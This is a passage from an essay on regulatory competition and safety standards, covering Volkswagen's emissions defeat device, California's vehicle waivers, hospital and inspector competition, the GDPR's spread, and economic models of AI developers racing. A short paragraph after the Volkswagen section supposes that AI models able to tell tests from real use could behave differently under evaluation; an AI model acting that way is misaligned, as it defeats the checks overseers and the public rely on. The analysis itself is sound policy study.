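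The older studies that Holzinger and Sommerer review have mixed results. Some found that firms respond to strict rules. American counties that failed federal air quality targets, and so faced tighter regulation, lost jobs and output in polluting industries compared with counties that met them. American firms in heavily polluting industries also invested more in countries with lax rules. Other studies found that environmental rules made no systematic difference to where manufacturers built their plants. Even the studies in which firms responded do not show that governments systematically relaxed their rules as a result. A common explanation is that complying with environmental rules costs most industries little compared with wages, so moving to escape them seldom pays. By contrast, competition between countries has driven down taxes on capital, as race-to-the-bottom theory predicts.

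A count of rule changes also misses regulatory chill, in which a government holds back from tightening a rule because it fears losing business. If a country would have tightened a limit five times but did so only three times for fear of losing factories, the count includes only the three increases in strictness. Standards may therefore have risen less than they would have without competition.

### Volkswagen and the limits of a test

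Perkins and Neumayer graded countries by their laws, so a country with Euro 4 gets the same grade whether its cars are clean on the road or only in the laboratory. Emissions can be much higher on the road. In the mid-2000s Volkswagen wanted to sell more diesel cars in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides were becoming much stricter. Volkswagen later admitted in court that its staff had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers. They wrote software that recognised an official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test.

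In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported road tests in which two Volkswagen models far exceeded the legal emissions limit. California's regulator and the EPA pressed the company for an explanation and would not approve its 2016 diesel models without one. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. The EPA said the cars' emissions on the road were up to 40 times the legal limit, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

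Volkswagen wanted access to a large, strict market, which in Vogel's theory gives a firm a reason to raise its standard. But access depended on passing a laboratory test, and cheating was cheaper than cleaning the exhaust. Drivers could not have detected the difference and had little reason to look for it, since other people breathed most of the fumes. Cars could also do better in the laboratory than on the road without fraud. Tests of modern European diesel cars in 2014 found that their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road averaged about seven times the limit. From 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a road test as well.

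An AI developer has a similar incentive if its access to a market depends on a fixed set of tests. If models can tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues find, the same gap between behavior in tests and in real use could arise without anyone planning it.

### California's waiver since 2025

California's power to set stricter limits has always depended on federal permission. The EPA has granted the state more than 75 waivers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026). Its decisions on greenhouse gases, however, have changed with the president. The agency refused California's first request in 2007 and granted it in 2009. It granted a second waiver in 2013, withdrew it in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

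In 2025 Congress repealed three of California's waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in the Senate repeal a recent federal regulation. The EPA had reclassified the waivers as regulations and sent them to Congress. According to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*, one waiver covered a rule requiring every new passenger vehicle sold in the state to be zero-emission by 2035, and another covered a rule requiring a growing share of zero-emission trucks. The third covered limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks. California and ten other states sued on June 12, the day President Trump signed the repeals, according to Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*, and the case is still undecided.

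Toyota, General Motors and other car makers had lobbied for relief from California's rules, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. German makers had supported strict rules in the 1980s, and the difference probably lies in what each rule required. The Germans had already developed cars that met the American limits, so strict rules at home cost them little and burdened their rivals. The 2035 rule required large spending still to come. It also depended on customers choosing to buy electric cars, whereas makers could fit a catalytic converter to every car themselves.

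California responded by falling back on its older rules. It still enforces the limits on smog and greenhouse gases that applied to cars in 2025, which manufacturers already meet, but no longer requires them to sell electric cars. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), has since made this arrangement permanent. Some manufacturers want to be free of the older rules too. According to CARB, as cited in the trade publication Heavy Duty Trucking, vehicle manufacturers argued in a court filing that CARB's earlier certification requirements were defunct.

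The federal government then tried to undo the older rules as well. On June 12, 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the ones behind the limits that California had fallen back on. EPA (2026) argued that each waiver was a regulation that previous administrations should have submitted. On September 2 a federal judge blocked the move and ordered the agency to restore the earlier position while California's lawsuit continues. The administration appealed. In November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, but Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, notes that the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeals. Although California has lost its most ambitious rules, it therefore still enforces stricter car limits than the federal government, which has withdrawn its own limits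 on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

California's standards were a weaker ratchet than their long history suggested, because they were easier to reverse. Sixty years of rules, 17 states that had copied them and a large share of the country's car buyers did not protect the 2035 rule, whose waiver lasted about five months. The older limits have survived so far, partly because carmakers had already built their cars to meet them and partly because of a court order and a missed deadline in the Senate. The repeal looks harder to reverse, because the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a repealed regulation in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. If the courts uphold the repeal, a later president could not simply grant the three waivers again, as Obama and Biden did with earlier ones.

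## 1990 to 2020: Product and service safety when firms compete

Economists have measured how safety differs between markets with many and few rivals. English hospitals are the most useful case because the government introduced competition between them twice, under different rules. Stronger competition was associated with more heart-attack deaths under the first set of rules and fewer under the second.

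### Two rounds of hospital competition

In 1991 the government split the National Health Service, which provides tax-funded care free of charge, into buyers and sellers. Local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets to buy hospital care, and hospitals competed for their contracts, which usually lasted a year. Buyers and hospitals could bargain over price and quality. But the government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999, so buyers knew far more about price than about quality.

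In *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (2000, journal version 2004), Propper, Burgess and Green compared 202 hospital trusts using data from 1995 to 1998. They measured competition mainly by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive, relative to the local population. They measured quality by the share of patients aged 50 and over who died in hospital within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, hospital type and size, and local unemployment, they found higher death rates where competition was stronger. The average death rate was 19%, and the adjusted rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of competition than at the 25th.

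That is a small effect, and hospitals in crowded areas may have had sicker patients in ways the data did not capture. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) dealt with part of this problem by following hospitals from 1991 to 1999, as the government first promoted competition and later discouraged it. In the version they published in 2008, while competition was in force, heart-attack deaths fell more slowly in competitive areas, but waiting times there improved. Hospitals seem to have put more effort into waiting times, which buyers could see, and less into aspects of care that buyers could not see.

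In 2006 the government tried again, letting patients who needed planned treatment choose between five hospitals. It fixed the price of each procedure, so a hospital could no longer win business by charging less. An online booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a public website published death and infection rates.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper's *Death by Market Power* (2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007, before and after the reform. Death rates improved more in less concentrated markets, where one or two hospitals did not treat most of the patients. A market 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate 2.46% lower after the reform, or about a third of a percentage point on an average of 13.2%. Deaths from all causes showed a similar but smaller effect, and spending did not detectably rise. The same test on 2001 and 2003, both before the reform, found no effect,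 which makes it less likely that competitive areas were improving anyway. In the final version of 2013, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least.

### Why the deaths moved in opposite directions

Competition makes buyers more sensitive to both price and quality, because they have somewhere else to go. Which effect wins depends on how well they can see each. Suppose a hospital keeps any surplus it makes. Let *a* be the percentage of patients it loses when it raises its price by 1%, and *b* the percentage it gains when it spends 1% more on quality. If the hospital sets its own price *p*, its most profitable spending on quality per patient, *z*, satisfies

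z / p = b / a

If the government fixes the price, *a* drops out. With other costs of *c* per patient, the best choice is

z = (p − c) × b / (1 + b)

More competition now raises spending on quality whenever it raises *b* at all. In the invented example below, other costs are £600 per patient. With few rivals, *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4. With more rivals, *a* doubles to 4 but *b* rises only to 0.6, because buyers can compare prices more easily than death rates.

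| Case | Price | Spending on quality per patient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Few rivals | £2,000 | £400 |
| More rivals, hospital sets the price | £1,000 | £150 |
| More rivals, government fixes the price at £2,000 | £2,000 | £525 |

English hospitals in the 1990s were supposed to charge their average cost, so they had less freedom in setting prices than the hospital in the example. But a hospital that has to cover its costs can lower its price only by cutting those costs, which leads to much the same result.

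According to the formulas, fixing prices and publishing quality should each help. The English evidence cannot separate their effects, because both changed between the periods. Fixed prices may well have mattered more, since the information was limited. The website with death rates opened only in 2007, the last year of the comparison, and in one official survey just 45% of patients recalled having a choice of hospital.

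Ambulances take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so these patients did not choose where they were treated. Gaynor and colleagues treat their survival as a sign of how well the whole hospital is run, which is plausible, but they did not observe the mechanism linking competition to survival. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, reviewed the studies from both periods and questioned whether they supported the government's plans for more competition.

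Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, also sets the prices it pays, and evidence from it mostly agrees with the later English result. Koch, Wendling and Wilson (2018) studied Medicare heart patients from 2005 to 2012. In three of the four patient groups, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of market concentration among cardiologists was associated with 5 to 7% higher mortality. An earlier study of hospitals around Los Angeles found the opposite, so fixed prices make competition more likely to improve care but do not guarantee it.

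### Inspectors who depend on the people they inspect

New York State also fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, and drivers learn the result immediately. Competition still lowered the testing standard because most drivers want their vehicles to pass.

Private garages carry out the tests under state licence. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages from 2007 to 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the effect. Garages have good reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and repairs bring in far more than the test fee of $11 or $27.

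Garages in busy areas might simply see cleaner cars, but several comparisons point to cheating:

- Garages that test only their own organisation's fleet, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer. It was close to zero in newer cars.
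- It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
- Garages in their first year responded much more strongly than established ones. They needed customers and could not attract them with a low introductory price.

Credit ratings have a similar structure. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to default, and investors use the rating for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the older agencies' ratings were higher by the equivalent of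 a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn also adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for firms' financial accounts, the figure fell to one in nine.

The ratings also became less informative. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. They think this is probably because a new rival reduces the future profits that, as Klein and Leffler argued, give a firm a reason to be honest.

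The finding on ratings is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Research on the ratings of governments is also mixed. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The evidence from New York is stronger because it includes comparison cases, the fleet garages and the newer cars, in which the motive or the means to cheat is missing.

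The effect of competition seems to depend a great deal on who pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. Analysts' forecasts also prove right or wrong within months, while a bond may take ten years or more to default.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes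 together, it doesn't show how much the random assignment achieved by itself.

An AI developer that hires its own auditor, like the New York driver, wants a pass, and strangers would bear much of the harm if the pass were undeserved. The catastrophes that matter most are also rarer than bond defaults, so a careless auditor could keep its reputation for many years. Licensing more audit firms would probably make audits cheaper and quicker, but could also make them more lenient, especially at new firms without clients. A public body that assigned the auditors and paid them from a common levy would remove most of the pressure to be lenient. Auditors could still compete, but for the approval of a body that wants accurate results.

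### Grades that customers can read

A published grade can make a safeguard more profitable for a firm by making it visible to customers. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers became more responsive to hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

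The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades appeared. Illness then fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants evidently cared about the grade, but better scores may partly reflect tidier kitchens on inspection day or more lenient inspectors.

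Car crash ratings have a better record. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and Europe's Euro NCAP programme followed in 1997. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This shows that the ratings reflected real differences in safety, but not how much of the improvement in cars was due to publishing them.

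Carmakers respond to what testers measure, sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

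Crash ratings work partly because buyers want cars that protect them in a crash. Few buyers will pay much for cleaner exhaust, and competition seems to have weakened compliance with emissions rules. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fierce competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions tests.

### Airline profits and the Boeing 737 MAX

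Competition could also reduce safety by leaving firms with less money to spend on it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, and the link was clearest among smaller carriers. Profits can fall for many reasons besides competition, such as expensive fuel or a recession. The national accident rate kept falling after the government stopped controlling fares in 1978, even though competition became much stronger. Airlines still had to meet federal safety rules, which probably limited how much a struggling airline could cut back on safety.

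The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which people blame competition for a safety failure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Official inquiries found that in both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software.

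In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competitor to the Boeing 737. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, announced a large Airbus order in July 2011. Boeing had considered building an entirely new aircraft, but the next month it committed to an updated 737, the MAX. It then promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. This promise gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

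The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to put cost and schedule ahead of safety. The documents make this believable, but competition's share of the blame can only be inferred, because nobody can observe what Boeing would have done without Airbus. Airbus faced the same rivalry and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo. Weak competition may also have contributed, because an airline that lost confidence in Boeing could turn only to Airbus, which had a waiting list of several years.

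The case also fits the evidence on inspectors. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. They were in a worse position than a garage in New York, because a garage has other customers.

### Conditions that make rivalry safer

These studies suggest that competition tends to raise safety under three conditions: buyers can see quality, sellers face limited pressure on price, and the people or firms being inspected cannot choose their inspectors. The evidence for limiting price pressure is the weakest because it comes largely from health care, where a public payer can fix prices. Few other markets have such a payer, and fixed prices can also protect inefficient firms.

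Publishing information about quality improves safety only if buyers want the quality being measured. Patients want to survive and drivers want protection in a crash, but the owner of a polluting car wants a certificate. When the harm falls mainly on other people, customers may use published results to find the most lenient inspector. Independent inspection is therefore most important for standards that buyers have little interest in.

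## 2012 to 2026: Data protection and the Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the European Union can set standards for businesses around the world without other countries' agreement. She developed the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. As Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains, the rules spread through markets rather than through treaties or the threat of sanctions. Europe regulates how firms treat people in Europe, and some firms then find it easiest to treat everyone that way.

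Data protection is a standard example of the Brussels effect and a good place to test it. The EU's main privacy law took effect on a single day in May 2018, so researchers could compare what websites did before and after.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford names five conditions, which Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, lists:

1. The market is large. A firm can avoid a small country's strict rule by leaving, but few want to give up the EU's nearly 450 million people.
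2. The regulator has the capacity to write detailed rules and to punish firms that break them.
3. The jurisdiction chooses strict rules. The United States had a large market and experienced regulators in 2018, but no comprehensive federal privacy law to export.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers rarely emigrate to escape a privacy law, and a firm that wants to serve them must comply wherever its headquarters are. Capital can leave, so a tax on it fails this condition.
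5. The firm's conduct is costly to split by region. Bradford calls such conduct nondivisible, meaning that following one standard everywhere costs less than running separate versions.

The first four conditions explain why a firm obeys European rules in Europe. Whether it also applies them elsewhere depends on the fifth. Let *D* be the yearly cost of running two versions, *L* the profit a firm gives up by applying the strict version outside Europe, and *B* the profit it gains from customers there who value the protection. The firm applies the strict version everywhere if

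D + B > L

Suppose two websites could each earn an extra $1 a year per American user by not extending European data protections to Americans. Running separate versions for Europeans and Americans would cost either site $3 million a year, and *B* is zero. A site with 1 million American users would lose only $1 million by using the strict version everywhere, so it does. A site with 20 million would lose $20 million, so it runs two versions. If sites extend European rules to avoid the cost of a second version, smaller sites should therefore do so more often.

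The Brussels effect is de facto when firms follow European rules where no law requires it, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. Vogel's California effect, which depends on exporters' support for stricter laws at home, is closer to the de jure form.

The European law has served as a model for Brazil, Japan, South Korea and several American states, but it is hard to tell how much of the copying to attribute to it. Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran note in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that California's privacy law, in force since January 2020, could instead explain the many privacy bills in other states.

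### What websites did when the law took effect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. It gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data. It covers European firms wherever their users are, and foreign firms that target people in the EU. Before the GDPR, the maximum fine for a privacy violation ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

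Most websites load material from other companies to show advertisements, count visitors or play videos, and each request can pass on data about the visitor. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted these requests on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The average site contacted about 16 outside domains, seven of which set cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser. The table shows the immediate change when the GDPR took effect, adjusted for trends before and after that date.

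| Website's location | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a de facto Brussels effect. The fall was statistically clear but small, and it did not last. These sites' use of cookies had returned to its old level by October, and by November they were contacting many more outside domains than before the GDPR. Some of the initial fall may not have been voluntary, because firms outside Europe were unsure whether the law covered them, and a site with a few European visitors might have cut back to be safe.

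Peukert and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the GDPR caused the falls, because no group of websites was certain to be unaffected by it. However, one of their checks supports the claim, as it found no significant change among piracy sites, which have little reason to worry about privacy law.

*Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) covers more than 27,000 leading sites as seen by a visitor in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer outside suppliers, but the total had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Use of advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely, fell by 24% at first and was still down 6% at the end of the year.

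Weak enforcement probably explains part of the rebound, although websites' use of outside suppliers had already been growing for years. European regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none for websites' cookie practices until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technical resources. Europe thus had the large market and strict rules that Bradford's theory calls for, but its capacity to enforce those rules was much weaker than the maximum fines suggested.

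The design of the fines seems to have mattered too. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of European users cut more suppliers than sites with a large share or none. They suggest this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A firm with €1 billion in sales, including €10 million in Europe, could be fined €40 million, four times its European sales.

Both studies found that the GDPR favoured the largest suppliers. Websites were more likely to keep well-known suppliers when they cut back, and in Johnson and colleagues' data this raised market concentration by 17% within a week. Like the fall in suppliers, the increase had disappeared by the end of the year except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Peukert and colleagues measured a smaller increase of 1.7%. Google lost business but its rivals lost more, so its share rose by 0.3 percentage points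 from 29.7%. A website can be liable for what its supplier does with visitors' data, which makes a large supplier with many lawyers look safer. A strict standard can therefore reduce competition among the firms that have to meet it.

### Whether Americans received European rights

In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, about half of them among the most visited in the United States. For 150 of the American sites, he checked the April and October 2018 policies against nine of the GDPR's requirements, such as the right to have data deleted.

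By October, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the nine requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. On average, the sites met 3.0 requirements for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. Fifty-eight sites openly gave Europeans better terms. Amazon rewrote its policy for Europe and left its American one unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved several rights for users in Europe. Studies that only check whether a firm uses one policy for both markets can therefore overstate how far European protections have spread.

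Frankenreiter then looked at 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, to see which had done so for everyone. Larger sites were more likely to have done so, and the share of European users made no clear difference. If the cost of running two versions had been decisive, smaller sites and those with many European users should have been more likely to apply the changes to everyone. Dating and adult sites were also much more likely to do so, presumably because their customers care more about privacy than most. In the formula above, *B* seems to have mattered more than *D*. Large companies may also have hoped to persuade American lawmakers that a new privacy law was unnecessary.

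This is good evidence that leading websites can split their users by region at an acceptable cost, but weaker evidence about small sites, because nearly all of his sample came from the country's most popular sites. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites accounted for most of the fall in outside suppliers. But four of the five largest online services extended European protections worldwide, so the number of people who benefited may be much larger than one would expect from the number of websites.

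The two studies also measured different things. A firm can easily limit the right to have data deleted to Europeans, since a clerk or a program only has to check where the request came from. Removing a supplier's code from a page changes the page for every visitor unless the firm builds a second one. European rules should therefore spread further when they affect product design than when they give customers rights on request. A developer could let only European users complain about a model's decision, but if it makes a model safer before release, customers everywhere may get the safer model.

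### Whether competition itself protects privacy

The GDPR's effect on concentration matters more if competition improves privacy, as the best large study suggests it does. In *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020) recorded almost every app in Google's Play Store each quarter from October 2015 to January 2018, about 1.5 million in all. They sorted the apps into several thousand small markets using the similar apps that Google suggests beside each one. They then counted how many of 25 sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, each app requested, and found an average of 1.33.

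*Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*, a summary from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports that apps with a larger market share and apps in more concentrated markets requested more permissions. Apps with high market shares were also more likely to pass data to other companies.

Collecting more data might be a result of an app's success or a cause of it. To separate these possibilities from the effect of competition, Kesler and colleagues used Google's July 2016 announcement of eight new app categories, which developers could not have predicted. The new categories made it easier for users to find competing apps. Concentration fell in the affected markets, and the apps that Google moved then requested fewer sensitive permissions. Competition may not explain the whole decrease, because the new categories may also have brought in users who compared apps more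 carefully.

The link between market power and data requests appeared only among free apps. Users of a free app give up data and attention instead of money, so a request for more data works much like a higher price. On this reading, competition protected privacy the way it usually keeps prices down. Users could also see the requests, because the store listed each app's permissions and required users to accept them before installing it. They could not see what the developer later did with the data, so competition should do less to improve that.

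Other evidence is less favourable to small firms. Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, cites earlier work by Kummer and Schulte themselves, in which larger firms collected less sensitive data than smaller ones. The two findings are compatible, because a large firm can face strong rivals and a small one can dominate a niche. Takeovers may also worsen privacy. Affeldt (2024), in *The Economic Impact of the DMA*, reports that apps tended to become free after a takeover but to request more sensitive permissions, apparently because the new owners collected data instead of charging money.

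Firms can also compete by selling privacy as a feature. In 2018 Apple's Safari browser began blocking cookies that follow users between sites, and Firefox announced similar protection soon afterwards. Peukert and colleagues observed a further fall in cookies that autumn, even on sites outside the GDPR's reach, and suggest that the browser changes may have caused it. In 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency on the iPhone, which requires apps to ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. Apple charges for the iPhone, so it depends less on advertising than companies whose products are free and can more easily afford to restrict it.

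The prompt also shows how a firm can use a privacy standard against its rivals. Sokol and Zhu (2022), in *Harming Competition and Consumers Under the Guise of Protecting Privacy*, argue that it harmed both competition and consumers. Apple's definition of tracking covers combining a user's data with data from other companies. It excludes advertising based only on data from a company's own services, and Apple has many such services. Apps that lose advertising income may also start charging users, and Apple takes a commission on many of those payments. Kesler (2022), in *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy-Centric Policies*, also emphasizes that a platform that sets the privacy rules helps choose the winners, including itself, but weighs this against the benefit to users.

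Both descriptions of the prompt can be true. Users gained a real choice, and Apple gained an advantage over companies that depend on its phones to reach customers. A firm can profit greatly from a safeguard because it weakens competitors, and such a firm has a reason to write the standard so that its own conduct passes.

### Europe loosens its own rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reduce businesses' compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The part on the EU's AI Act moved faster, and member states gave it final approval in June 2026, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026).

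The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. Member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which determines how much the law covers, but make it easier to train AI on such data. Member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaigning website GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

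Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government led the Council's talks, said the agreement maintained high privacy standards (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the agreement would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy. Turki (2026) adds in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission made its proposal without fully assessing the consequences, and describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken workers' rights over their data.

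Swire distinguishes laxer rules from worse outcomes, so a jurisdiction that relaxes its rules to help its firms compete is not necessarily in a race to the bottom. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which venture capital investment in European technology firms fell when the GDPR took effect, so some of its requirements may have done more harm than good. Without a full assessment, it is hard to tell whether those are the requirements the Commission has chosen to relax.

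The GDPR has been a partial ratchet. It has survived for more than eight years, and member states chose to keep its central definition even while trying to reduce costs. Changing it is difficult because the Council and the Parliament must both agree. However, Bradford's third condition, strict rules, is a political choice that Europe can reverse on its own, whereas the US Congress forced the reversal of California's car rules.

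If Europe does loosen the GDPR, the de facto effect could fade sooner than the de jure effect. A company that extended European protections to everyone can withdraw them whenever it likes. Airbnb promised in April 2018 to erase users' data on request, but by January 2019 it had limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions", although the GDPR had not changed. Brazil, Japan and South Korea have their own privacy laws, which would stay in force until their legislatures changed them.

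## 2013 to 2026: Economic models of AI developers choosing between speed and safety

Researchers could study hospitals, garages and websites through the records they left, but AI developers may face a race without a close precedent, in which the winner gains a lasting lead and a disaster would hurt every competitor. Economists have therefore modelled the choice between speed and safety directly. Their models can show what has to be true for competition to make developers less careful, but not how AI companies actually behave. The models often reach different conclusions, usually because they make different assumptions about whether firms can respond to each other and whether slowing down makes anyone safer.

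### A race for a single prize

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013 and published it in 2016. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the safety level it chose.

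A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and when it is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad for a team as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that giving every team 0 assumes a disaster affects all firms equally.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. It then receives about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The second team will undercut the leader unless

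s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is lower. A leader with a tiny lead can keep it only by taking almost no precautions.

More teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With *n* teams, the average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1), so average safety is μ/((*n* + 1)*e*), provided μ is no larger than *e*. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), which is higher. A team without this information always loses safety by cutting it but gains only if the cut decides the race, whereas a close second that knows the gap can cut exactly as much as it needs to. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1.

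| Teams | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The percentages are high because μ is set to 1, so cutting safety can help a team as much as skill can. A larger μ makes skill more important and the race safer. Another pessimistic assumption is that teams choose only once, so they cannot reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one.

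Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered how developers might do better in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises it, all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same relative positions. Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation easier:

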